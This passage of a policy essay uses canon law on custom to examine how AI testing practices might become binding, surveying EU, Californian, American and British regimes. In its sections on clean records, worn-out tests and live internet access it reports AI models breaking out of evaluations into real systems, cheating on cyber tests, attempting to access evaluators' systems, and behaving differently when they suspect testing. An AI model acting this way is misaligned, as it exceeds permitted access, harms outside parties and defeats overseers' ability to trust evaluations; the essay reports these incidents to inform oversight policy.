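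It is hard to tell whether any of this has happened yet. The closest thing to a test is California's law, which since January 2026 has obliged large developers to comply with the frameworks they write. This gives them a reason to promise less, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers reported the weaker commitments to pause six months after the law took effect. Competition could also explain the weaker commitments, and at least some of the rewriting probably had nothing to do with California. But unlike the endorsement in the last column, the law holds each company to its own promises, so a developer that promises little has little to comply with, whatever its rivals have promised.

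## When a practice is good enough to bind, and how it stops binding

A safety test could be useless or even harmful even if every leading developer ran it and regarded it as a duty. Canon law helps to keep bad customs from becoming law by requiring that a custom be reasonable and that it last thirty years, unless the legislator approves it sooner.

### What makes a custom unreasonable

According to the Catholic Encyclopedia, a custom must be reasonable to become law, because law is "an ordination of reason". A custom is unreasonable if it conflicts with divine law, if the proper authority has prohibited it, or if it leads people into sin and harms the common good. A custom that displaces a written law also needs a good reason, because even a legislator may revoke a law only for just cause.

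A custom's age doesn't make up for any of this. Even an immemorial custom can displace a written law only if circumstances have changed enough to make the custom reasonable. If a parish has led its annual procession over the same wooden bridge for two hundred years and the bridge is now rotten, the earlier safe crossings are no reason to cross it this year.

Most of this carries over to AI testing. A practice would be unreasonable if a regulator had already rejected it, or if it did more harm than it prevented, for example if developers published a pathogen's design to prove that their model could produce it. The nearest equivalent to divine law is probably general criminal law, since no regulator could oblige a company to let its model break into strangers' computers. The parallel is loose, because a parliament can change criminal law and no pope can change divine law.

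The canonists' list, however, does not include whether a custom works. That hardly matters for a fast, which people keep out of devotion. But developers run a test to find something out, and requiring everyone to run a test that can't find it wastes time and gives false comfort. Regulators do sometimes adopt pointless rules from industry, as they did in American workplace safety. For AI, then, a test should count as reasonable only if it can detect the danger it is meant to detect.

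### What thirty years prove

The encyclopedia explains why many canonists wanted a custom contrary to the law to last as long as forty years. A community "will only slowly persuade itself" to give up an old law for a new one, so a long period is evidence that people have made up their minds. It also gives a superior time to object, as the bishops of Toulouse recognised. Neither source makes this point, but a long period also shows what effects the custom has. In thirty years, several priests and a few sceptics will have seen a parish keep the fast through hard winters, and somebody would have noticed if it made people ill.

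The first two kinds of evidence have fairly quick substitutes. Companies can sign an agreement to show that they have made up their minds, as six did with the White House accord. A regulator can publish a proposal and allow three months for anyone, including itself, to object. Experience is much harder to replace, because the oldest safety frameworks date only from September 2023 and the models have changed a great deal since.

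### Counting clean releases

A regulator might count releases instead of years. Suppose developers have followed a testing practice for thirty releases and none has led to a serious incident. If each release has the same chance *p* of leading to one, independently of the others, the chance of *n* releases in a row without a serious incident is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run of *n* trials would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and the bound is about 3/*n*.

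For thirty clean releases, the bound is about one in ten (9.5% without the approximation). This is the highest failure rate that the record doesn't rule out, and the true rate may be much lower. Under Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely, the chance that the next release fails is 1/(*n* + 2), or about 3%. But few people would accept either figure if a failure meant a catastrophe. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 clean releases.

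A parish that keeps an annual fast for thirty years also has only thirty observations of the practice. That small number is acceptable in canon law because a bad fast does limited harm each year and the people it harms can complain.

The formula's bound is too low for AI because its assumptions are false. Developers build each new model to be more capable than the last, so past releases are not a representative sample of future ones. If only the last ten of the thirty resemble the next model, the bound rises to about 26%. If none of the thirty does, the formula gives no bound.

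Failures are not independent either, so thirty evaluations that share a faulty set-up are closer to one observation than to thirty. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber evaluations. The same outside partner had built the evaluations in all four. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

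The same episode shows how a record can look clean when it isn't. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, which happened in January 2026, only in August, after discovering a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Few organisations will search that thoroughly. If people notice only half of all failures, the bound on the failure rate doubles, and thirty apparently clean releases are compatible with a failure in one of every five.

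A more basic problem is that a clean record may have nothing to do with the test. Suppose one new model in fifty is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. There is about a 55% chance that a run of thirty releases contains no such model, so a worthless test would more likely than not have a perfect record.

### When nothing goes wrong

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that a clean record can be worse than uninformative. They take their title from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Normalisation of deviance is the gradual process by which people break a safety norm, see no disaster follow, and come to regard the breach as normal. This can happen without anyone being reckless, since the managers who approved *Challenger*'s launch sincerely believed it was safe.

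Engineers had seen for years that hot gas was eroding the O-rings, the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. Each safe return made the erosion look more acceptable. On the night before *Challenger*'s launch in January 1986, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol argued against flying in freezing weather. But the burden of proof had shifted, and they now had to show that the launch was unsafe. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven astronauts.

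At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators had grown used to handling small anomalies with informal, unreported workarounds. When a relief valve stuck open in 1979, they faced a combination of faults that their training had not covered, and the reactor partly melted down. The third case is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed once in 2018 and again in 2019. Boeing had expanded the authority of a flight-control program in steps and judged each step acceptable. Its own employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator.

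Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms in these cases: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, organisational structures that keep warnings from the people who could act on them, and the weakening of independent oversight. They find all four at AI companies. When a model passes its tests and causes no trouble, the model seems safe and the tests seem adequate, which makes it harder to argue for stricter tests next time.

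This argument is awkward for anyone who likes the canonical model, because the process it describes closely resembles how a custom contrary to the law forms. People depart from a rule, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new rule. Aquinas took such departures as a sign that a law had stopped being useful, but the engineers Vaughan studied had stopped seeing a danger that was still there. Which reading is right depends mostly on how soon a mistake shows. People who drop a pointless fast quickly find out that they are no worse off. Severe risks from AI look more like the O-rings, which held on flight after flight until they failed.

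The argument has limits, and the paper acknowledges most of them. Its cases all ended in disaster, so they show how normalisation works but not how often it does damage. Many organisations must have been right to relax a rule. Engineers could inspect an O-ring and measure the erosion, while the warning signs in an AI model are more diffuse. AI developers also worry about these risks more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. The evidence that developers are drifting, such as repeated revisions of their safety policies, is also consistent with learning.

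Barkett and colleagues suggest distinguishing learning from drift by checking whether a company's revisions follow new safety information or competitors' moves. By that standard, Google's 2025 decision to drop its pledge on weapons looks like drift, since the company cited competition.

The paper also weakens the case for relying on a regulator. The 737 MAX had official approval, and FAA managers had overruled their own engineers' concerns. Barkett and colleagues argue that organisations can complete every required safety process and still fail, so more rules alone are unlikely to be enough. They want outside evaluators whose access doesn't depend on developers' cooperation and whose funding doesn't come from the companies they assess.

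### Tests that wear out

In canon law, a custom grows stronger with age, and the oldest are the hardest to revoke. But an AI test tends to get worse with age, because it stays the same while the models change.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, is an example. OpenAI released it in August 2024, and for a time developers routinely quoted their scores on it. In February 2026, eighteen months after the release, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on it. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the grading tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The benchmark measured programming skill rather than danger, but tests for dangerous abilities can also leak into training data.

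Models can also work out that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends, so it is of little use if the model behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested. The technical report behind that post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), finds that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

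A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't ruin the test if the model would have acted the same way without it. Anthropic tries to measure whether suspicion changes behaviour by having an investigator examine a model's internal states for signs that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. It found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) objects that the company hardly estimates how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because a regulator needs both estimates to correct the test's results.

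Tests of ability have other faults. UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and warns that its counts are lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. In one case a misconfiguration had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, while limits on computing power can make it look less capable. The institute found that raising those limits changes both the measured ability of models and the apparent speed of progress. If a rule fixed such a limit in 2026, tests under it would probably understate what models could do by 2028.

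### Testing the test

If neither years of use nor clean releases can show that a test works, a regulator needs evidence about the test itself. Barkett and colleagues say developers should treat past deployments as "precedent rather than proof" and produce new evidence of safety for each generation of models. This is sensible, but it doesn't specify what the evidence should be.

Researchers can check whether a safety test works by training a model to have a hidden ability or a bad habit, giving it to testers who don't know which model has been altered, and seeing whether the test finds the problem. UK AISI has run a similar exercise, an "auditing game" that compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

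The 3/*n* calculation also applies to planted dangers, and is much more useful there because every trial contains a danger. If a test catches thirty planted dangers out of thirty, the 95% upper bound on the share it misses is about one in ten. A laboratory might run thirty such trials in a few weeks and repeat them when a new generation of models appears. But the bound holds only for the kinds of danger that researchers thought to plant. A test could catch all of those and still miss one that arose by itself in training.

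A regulator could therefore require a recent trial of this kind, instead of a period of years, before endorsing a practice. Some sound practices would not qualify at first because nobody had tested them properly, but that seems a smaller loss than binding every developer to a test that doesn't work.

### How a custom ends

Under canon 28 of the Vatican's code, a contrary law or custom revokes a custom, so the legislator can end one at any time by making a law against it. But a law does not revoke centenary or immemorial customs unless it expressly mentions them, and a universal law does not revoke particular customs, such as those of a single diocese, unless it expressly mentions them. If Rome issued general rules on fasting that did not mention local customs, our imaginary parishes would still have to fast on the eve of their feast.

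The Catholic Encyclopedia adds two ways a custom can end that canon 28 does not mention. A custom can lose its force through disuse. Church authority can also declare that a custom is contrary to good morals and harms the faithful, which deprives it of whatever legal value people supposed it had. A similar declaration would suit a testing practice that turned out to be dangerous, because a regulator could make it without having a replacement ready.

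Contrary custom is far too slow for AI. The new practice would presumably have to meet the usual conditions itself, including thirty years of use if nobody approved it sooner, and its followers would be breaking the old custom all that time. Disuse may be quicker but is hard to interpret. Developers might stop running a test because every model now gets full marks on it, or because one company dropped it to save time and the others followed. If a regulator let disuse end a duty, rivals could escape the duty by neglecting it together. It makes more sense to treat disuse as a reason to review the test, and to keep the duty in force until the review is done.

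### The case of live internet access

Until the summer of 2026, UK AISI normally gave models live internet access in its cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026) explains that the access mirrored the tools an attacker would have. This was a good reason, since a model cut off from the internet may look less dangerous than it is.

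Then, in a routine test, the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network, with the public version's safeguards switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident on 4 August and paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It promised tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a review of how it designs them. By 1 October it had made these changes and could resume most of its testing.

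Anthropic had similar trouble. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and getting around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that the company still cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring and safeguards stop such behaviour. Anthropic had already done so for some of the riskiest cyber tests.

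Suppose a regulator had endorsed live internet access in cyber evaluations on 1 January 2026, making it a duty. The practice might not have qualified, because it isn't clear how many other developers followed it. But it would have looked reasonable, and the incidents that later discredited it were still unknown or had not happened. By October, Anthropic would have had to choose between breaking the rule and running tests it no longer trusted itself to control. Companies that had seen no incidents of their own would have had to keep using live access.

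The regulator could have revoked the duty, but it would first have had to learn of the incidents, decide how serious they were and follow its statutory procedure. It could also have reasonably argued for doing nothing, because turning off internet access makes tests less realistic, and a developer that does so may release a model whose abilities it has underestimated.

A duty worded as "give the model live internet access" would have forbidden the suspension. If the duty had instead been to "measure what the model could do with an attacker's tools", Anthropic could have tried a simulated internet, but a company could also have more easily run a weak substitute and called it equivalent.

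### Expiry dates, reviews and emergencies

An expiry date ends a duty on a fixed day unless the regulator renews it. This suits tests that become less useful over time, because the regulator needs fresh evidence to keep a test, rather than someone needing evidence to remove it. SWE-bench Verified lasted eighteen months, so the term should probably be a year or two at most. But a company that dislikes a good test can end it just by delaying its renewal, and an understaffed agency might let the test lapse even if no company interferes.

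A scheduled review leaves the duty in force until the regulator decides otherwise. This keeps a good test from lapsing through neglect, but a regulator with a backlog could leave developers running an obsolete one for years. Expiry seems the better default for specific methods, while review suits the general duty to test for a danger, which should not lapse because somebody missed a deadline.

Neither a two-year limit nor an annual review would have helped Anthropic. If the hypothetical endorsement of January 2026 had run for two years, the duty would have lasted until the end of 2027, and the first annual review would have come three months after the suspension. Only a right to depart from the rule in an emergency would have worked in time.

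Aquinas considered this problem in the question of the *Summa* just before the one on custom. In his example, a besieged city has a law that its gates must stay shut, but the enemy is chasing some of the city's defenders, who will be lost unless somebody lets them in. Aquinas thought those inside should open the gates, against the letter of the law. He allowed this only when the danger is too sudden to consult the authorities, who otherwise make the decision.

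His distinction works well for AI. An engineer who sees an agent attacking a stranger's server should be able to disconnect it without asking anyone. A suspension that covers every internal evaluation and may last for months is different. Anthropic had begun its review in July, so it would have had time to consult a regulator. A rule could let a developer depart from a practice at once but require it to notify the regulator within a few days. The departure could end after thirty days unless the regulator agreed to extend it.

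A company might abuse such a clause to drop a test it found expensive. The regulator could make this harder by requiring the company to publish the incident behind the departure, as Anthropic did in October without being asked, and to run the closest safe substitute in the meantime. A company that had to disclose an embarrassing failure and still pay for a test would gain little by inventing an emergency.

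## How governments now give AI testing practices legal force

A regulator would need the power to endorse testing practices before it could attach expiry dates or emergency clauses to an endorsement. Few regulators have that power, but governments have begun to give developers' testing practices some legal effect in quite different ways.

A testing practice can have strong or weak legal force. If it is a duty, a company that skips it has broken the law. Under a safe harbour, a company that follows the practice counts as complying with some broader duty, but may comply in another way. Under a presumption, the authority assumes that a company following the practice complies until somebody shows otherwise. A practice may also be only evidence, which a regulator weighs with everything else it knows. The proposal to make endorsed practices binding needs a duty, and most legal arrangements so far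 are weaker than that.

### The European Union's code of practice

The EU legislature required testing by statute without waiting for testing practices to become established. Article 55 of the AI Act (2024) covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A provider must evaluate such a model, including by attacking it as an adversary would. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

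Developers' usual practices still matter, because the act requires evaluation methods "reflecting the state of the art", which is hard to determine without looking at what competent developers do. Canon 27, under which custom is the best interpreter of laws, deals with the same situation.

Article 56 provides for more detail in a code of practice. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, organised the drafting from autumn 2024. Independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the text, and nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment on successive drafts. According to Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission published the final version in July 2025, after months of negotiation and three weeks before a legal deadline.

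The deadline gave companies a reason to cooperate. Article 56 allowed the Commission to set common rules itself if no code was ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office found the code inadequate. A company that disliked the experts' draft had to weigh it against the rules the Commission might write instead. On 1 August, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate.

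Much of the code's chapter on safety and security resembles the frameworks that developers had already written. A company that signs must adopt a framework, define levels of risk in advance, test its models against them and send the AI Office a report on each model. Elsewhere the experts went well beyond shared practice. They named four risks that every signatory must assess, including harmful manipulation, which only two of METR's twelve frameworks covered even five months later. The code also requires evaluation by qualified outsiders, unless the new model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched for an evaluator and found none. Outside access is one of the practices on which developers differ most. Bunge distinguishes approving a custom from writing a new law that resembles one, and these two requirements are closer to new law.

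Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta refused. Signatories can use the code to show that they meet Article 55, and Andrews reports that the Commission promised them a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty than companies that comply in other ways. But under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so it is not a true safe harbour. The act grants a presumption of conformity only to companies that follow harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

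Although Meta refused to sign, Article 55 still binds it, and it has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. This removes much of the chilling effect that endorsement could have on volunteers. In the invented example of two companies, volunteering stopped being worthwhile once it created a duty that the rival escaped. Meta's refusal only let it avoid a particular way of meeting its duty.

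### What "general validity" would add

The European Commission can go further than finding a code adequate and approve it by an implementing act, a binding measure that the AI Act empowers it to adopt. According to the Commission's guidance on a related code, about labelling AI-generated content, the AI Office and the AI Board must first assess a code and publish their assessment. The Commission may then approve the code, which gives it "general validity within the EU". A committee of member-state representatives votes on the implementing act beforehand, and the Commission cannot adopt it if a qualified majority votes against.

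*Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, a Portuguese government list, classifies Commission approval of a code as optional. The Commission does not appear to have used this power for the 2025 code, which seems to rest on the adequacy assessment alone.

The Commission's power to approve a code is the nearest thing in AI law to canon law's special approval. A legislature has given the regulator's consent legal effect in advance, the regulator would examine one identified set of practices, and its decision would be dated. The resemblance is weaker on the community's side, because canon law requires a community to have already followed the practice and intended it as law, whereas the Commission could approve a code whose requirements some signatories had never tried before signing.

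Approval also probably would not oblige Meta to follow the code. Article 55 requires a provider that does not adhere to "an approved code of practice" to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which would be an odd requirement if approval made the code compulsory. The EU's data protection law also provides for codes with general validity, and companies choose whether to join them, though codes under the two laws differ in other ways.

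On this reading, an approved code would resemble the 1969 permission for communion in the hand, giving those who follow the practice a more secure legal position without forcing it on anyone else. The common rules held in reserve under Article 56 would have bound every provider, but the Commission could have written them without regard to what developers do. The EU has not combined the code's basis in practice with the clearly binding force of common rules.

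The Commission has had the power to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When it sets a fine, it must take into account any commitments the company made under a code. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It is hard to tell how much the Commission has used these powers so far, and nobody will know how much protection the code gives until the Commission rejects a non-signatory's methods or challenges a signatory's.

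### California's enforceable promises

California leaves the content of the rules to the companies. Senate Bill 53 applies in full to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it sets and tests thresholds for catastrophic risk, uses outside assessors, and incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". If a company fails to follow its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty in court of up to $1 million for each violation.

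The bill took this shape in July 2025, when its author, Senator Scott Wiener, added a disclosure requirement for the largest AI companies. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* credits a working group convened by Governor Gavin Newsom. The group's report had recommended an approach it called "trust, but verify".

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, explains the reasoning behind the law. Regulating AI too early may entrench methods that don't work, while waiting may leave the public exposed to serious risks. Because the companies hold much of the technical knowledge, the law lets them design their own practices, but it requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public bodies the job of checking it. One of the writers has since moved to the state office that receives incident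 reports, and another to Anthropic.

No official approves a company's framework before it takes effect. The law therefore looks like standing approval. The legislature has consented in advance to whatever a company writes under the required headings, much as the pope consented in the canons to customs he would never hear of.

Yet California makes a company's framework enforceable in court with almost none of the conditions attached to standing approval. The framework binds at once rather than after thirty years of use. It binds even if no rival has adopted anything similar, and the attorney general need not show that the company's tests are any good. Because it binds only the company that wrote it, a closer parallel in canon law is the vow, which obliges only the person who makes it (canon 1193).

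If a company writes that it will give an outside evaluator four weeks with every major model before release, it breaks the law by launching after only one. If it writes that it "may" seek outside testing, the wording xAI chose for its thresholds, it can launch without any. A company can also change its promise without anyone's consent, though it must publish and justify a material change within thirty days. In the September case, if Anthropic's framework had promised to give each new model to Britain's AI Security Institute, bypassing the institute might have violated California law, but Anthropic could have deleted the promise first.

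The phrase "industry-consensus best practices" is the only place where an industry-wide custom might enter the act. A developer that left out a test all its rivals run would face questions about why. But the act requires it only to describe its approach to incorporating such practices, and appoints no one to decide when a consensus exists. A company could write that it finds human uplift studies too slow and relies on expert red teaming, and that statement would not breach the act. Critics can therefore judge a company's framework against a shared practice, but the practice does not create a new duty for the company.

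Singer and colleagues count the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California must make early. If officials accept general statements, companies will have every reason to write them. But if officials press for specifics, they will start to influence which tests count as sufficient, and the state will end up approving content.

For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, California's $1 million penalty is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's 3% ceiling would be $600 million. A large developer might prefer paying the Californian penalty to delaying a launch, although it would still face the publicity of a lawsuit and the risk of several violations at once.

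Singer and colleagues note that California's approach has spread to New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act requires serious incidents to be reported within 72 hours, while California usually allows fifteen days. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in American states and abroad, on making developers implement and publish safety frameworks. Safety frameworks are probably the clearest case so far of an AI safety practice becoming law. California made them compulsory two years after the first company published one. However, the legislature did this by ordinary statute, and it required companies to write a framework but left the choice of tests to each company.

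Congress could still undo the state laws. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June 2026, included a preemption clause that would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the clause, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that it could displace all three states' laws on frontier developers. The same draft would have created only a voluntary federal testing programme.

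### Washington's unpublished framework

The federal government has had more influence over releases than California, but on a weaker legal basis. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to the most capable models up to thirty days before release. Just Security points out that both of the order's main operative provisions use the word "voluntary", and that the order expressly creates no licensing scheme. It argues that the president could not have created one this way, because compulsory permits need a basis in statute. The order invokes no such statute, and courts would quickly block a licensing scheme that lacked one.

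On 12 June, before anyone had put the order into practice, the Commerce Department used a different law to force Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the version open to the public, and suggests it might preview how the administration would regulate AI. The models became available again on 1 July.

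Two weeks after the ban, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations that the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI went along with this but objected to making such government access permanent. A canonist looking for an intention to bind would have to count that objection as evidence against such an intention.

Commentators with very different politics have concluded that the United States now licenses frontier models. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, came out on the day OpenAI confirmed the restriction. It argued that events had shown that the order set up an involuntary preapproval regime. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the liberal Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only".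 An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, reaches the same conclusion.

They are right about the pressure, because a developer that has watched Commerce withdraw a competitor's flagship product will think hard before refusing officials an early look at its own. But "licensing" perhaps makes the arrangement sound more orderly than it is. An applicant for a licence can normally read the criteria, learn the reasons for a refusal and appeal. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, and The Information reported in November that officials were refusing to release information about it. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks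 to Politico quoted by PYMNTS. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" in which the government intervenes in particular companies without clear rules.

Under canon law, this would be neither legislation nor custom. Canon 7 provides that a law comes into being when the legislator promulgates it, and this framework is unpublished. Compliance with it could not become a custom either, because outsiders cannot see what the companies are complying with, and a company that fears an export ban is not acting freely. That pressure makes government testing more regular, but it also weakens the evidence that developers would take part anyway.

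### Three bills in Congress

Several members of Congress want to replace these improvisations with a statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious bills, none of which has passed. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Unlike the June draft, none would override stronger state laws.

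Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent verification organisations doing the testing. Hashim and colleagues think the Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does, and that a published statute would at least let companies know whose approval they need.

The FRONTIER Act also relies on such organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards. It began as a bipartisan bill. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presented it in July as part of the Great American AI Act framework. Obernolte, a Republican, is not formally attached to the revised version, which his Democratic colleague Lori Trahan now leads.

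The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican among its three sponsors, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before deployment, including for internal use. Models would have to meet government standards. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow.

Shared practice would matter least under the SAFE AI Act, since officials would both write the standards and run the tests. It would probably matter most under the FRONTIER Act, because a verification organisation with no federal standard to apply would likely judge a developer by the tests that other leading developers run. Custom might then gain weight through the verifiers' reports without a regulator's endorsement.

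Hashim and colleagues favour the SAFE AI Act but think its biggest problem is timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after eighteen months, about as long as SWE-bench Verified remained useful. Any of the bills also has to get past a president who opposes federal legislation and prefers the voluntary accord he signed with six companies in September.

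### Britain's best practice without a mandate

Britain is developing testing practices first and leaving legislation for later. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published by the AI Security Institute on 12 October 2026, describes how the institute will work with developers and others on methods that "could later inform formal technical standards". The institute says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". The plan follows the prime minister's commitment on 22 September to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems.

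The institute is acting because AI progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk. It is particularly concerned that risks now emerge earlier, while a company is still developing a model. That is a reason against fixing today's customs in law, because the most widely shared ones concern tests shortly before release. Those tests come too late if a model causes trouble inside the company's own systems months earlier.

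This is the official approach closest to how a custom forms. Companies would try a method, others would take it up, and a standards body might later write it down. But the institute would help design the practice from the start, so the result would reflect its judgment as well as the developers' habits. Since the institute makes no law, its approval would give a method prestige but no legal force. The same is true of the guidance that an international network of ten such bodies completed in July. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the American, Japanese and EU institutes among the network's members, which gives the guidance a wide audience.

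Britain could give testing methods some force through its own spending. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, the British institute's free evaluation software, and think it could become the industry's standard tool. They suggest that the institute help set requirements for firms that assess AI used in critical national infrastructure, and that the UK Accreditation Service certify the firms that meet them. An evaluator that wanted government work would then have to use approved methods. This would need a political decision to widen the institute's remit, but perhaps not a new statute. The requirements would apply only to evaluators, so even a certified evaluator couldn't test a model that its developer declined to hand over.

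The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants Parliament to grant the missing powers. Its report, *Guardrails for growth*, appeared on 18 November, after AI agents had broken out of test environments and entered government systems. The committee found that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to models or "action when public and company safety assessments differ". If the institute concluded that a model was unsafe to release and the developer disagreed, the developer's view would prevail. The committee listed the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment as a separate gap. Its proposals include a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

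The committee's view of who should decide is close to the canonists'. Research institutions and companies can inform decisions about which risks society accepts, but those decisions "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". The committee's reason is accountability rather than theology, since voters can remove a government that accepts the wrong risks but not a company's safety team.

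Ministers have so far kept their options open. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to ask the government whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform, and whether it was considering additional statutory requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). On 23 September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to another committee that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The White House's request to withhold new models from the British institute became public the next day. Access returned after 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, and the minister had no legal power to speed this up.

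### The routes compared

In the table, "approves" refers to the content of the testing practice, which is often separate from passing the law behind it. A legislature or regulator wrote, or would write, every testing duty that reaches companies that never volunteered for it. No government has yet endorsed a practice that developers already shared and thereby made it compulsory for the rest.

| Route | Who starts it | Who approves it | Whom it binds | Effect |
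|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The legislature | The legislature | All providers of systemic-risk models | Duty to test, method left open |
| EU code of practice, as it stands | The AI Office, with independent experts drafting | The Commission and the AI Board, as adequate | Signatories | Evidence of compliance and lighter supervision |
| EU code with general validity (apparently unused) | The same | The Commission, after member states vote | Probably still only those who adhere | Stronger than adequacy, but unsettled |
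| California's SB 53 | Each developer | Nobody | The developer that wrote the framework | Duty to keep its own promises |
| US voluntary framework | The executive | The executive, in an unpublished text | Nobody on paper | No legal duty, but a risk of a blocked release |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Congress | The new regulator | Developers of advanced models | Approval needed before release |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Congress | No binding federal standards; private verifiers test | Developers of advanced models | Evaluation, with a government power to block |
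| SAFE AI Act (proposed) | Congress | The new regulator | Developers of advanced models | Duty to meet government standards |
| UK best practice | The AI Security Institute and developers | Nobody with legal power | Nobody | Possible basis for later standards |

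## What happened when regulators in other industries approved industry practice

Regulators outside AI have been approving private rules since the 1930s. An American workplace regulator adopted such rules wholesale, then spent more than a decade revoking some of them. A nuclear regulator has had better results by reviewing its industry's guidance section by section and rejecting parts of it.

### Workplace safety rules adopted all at once

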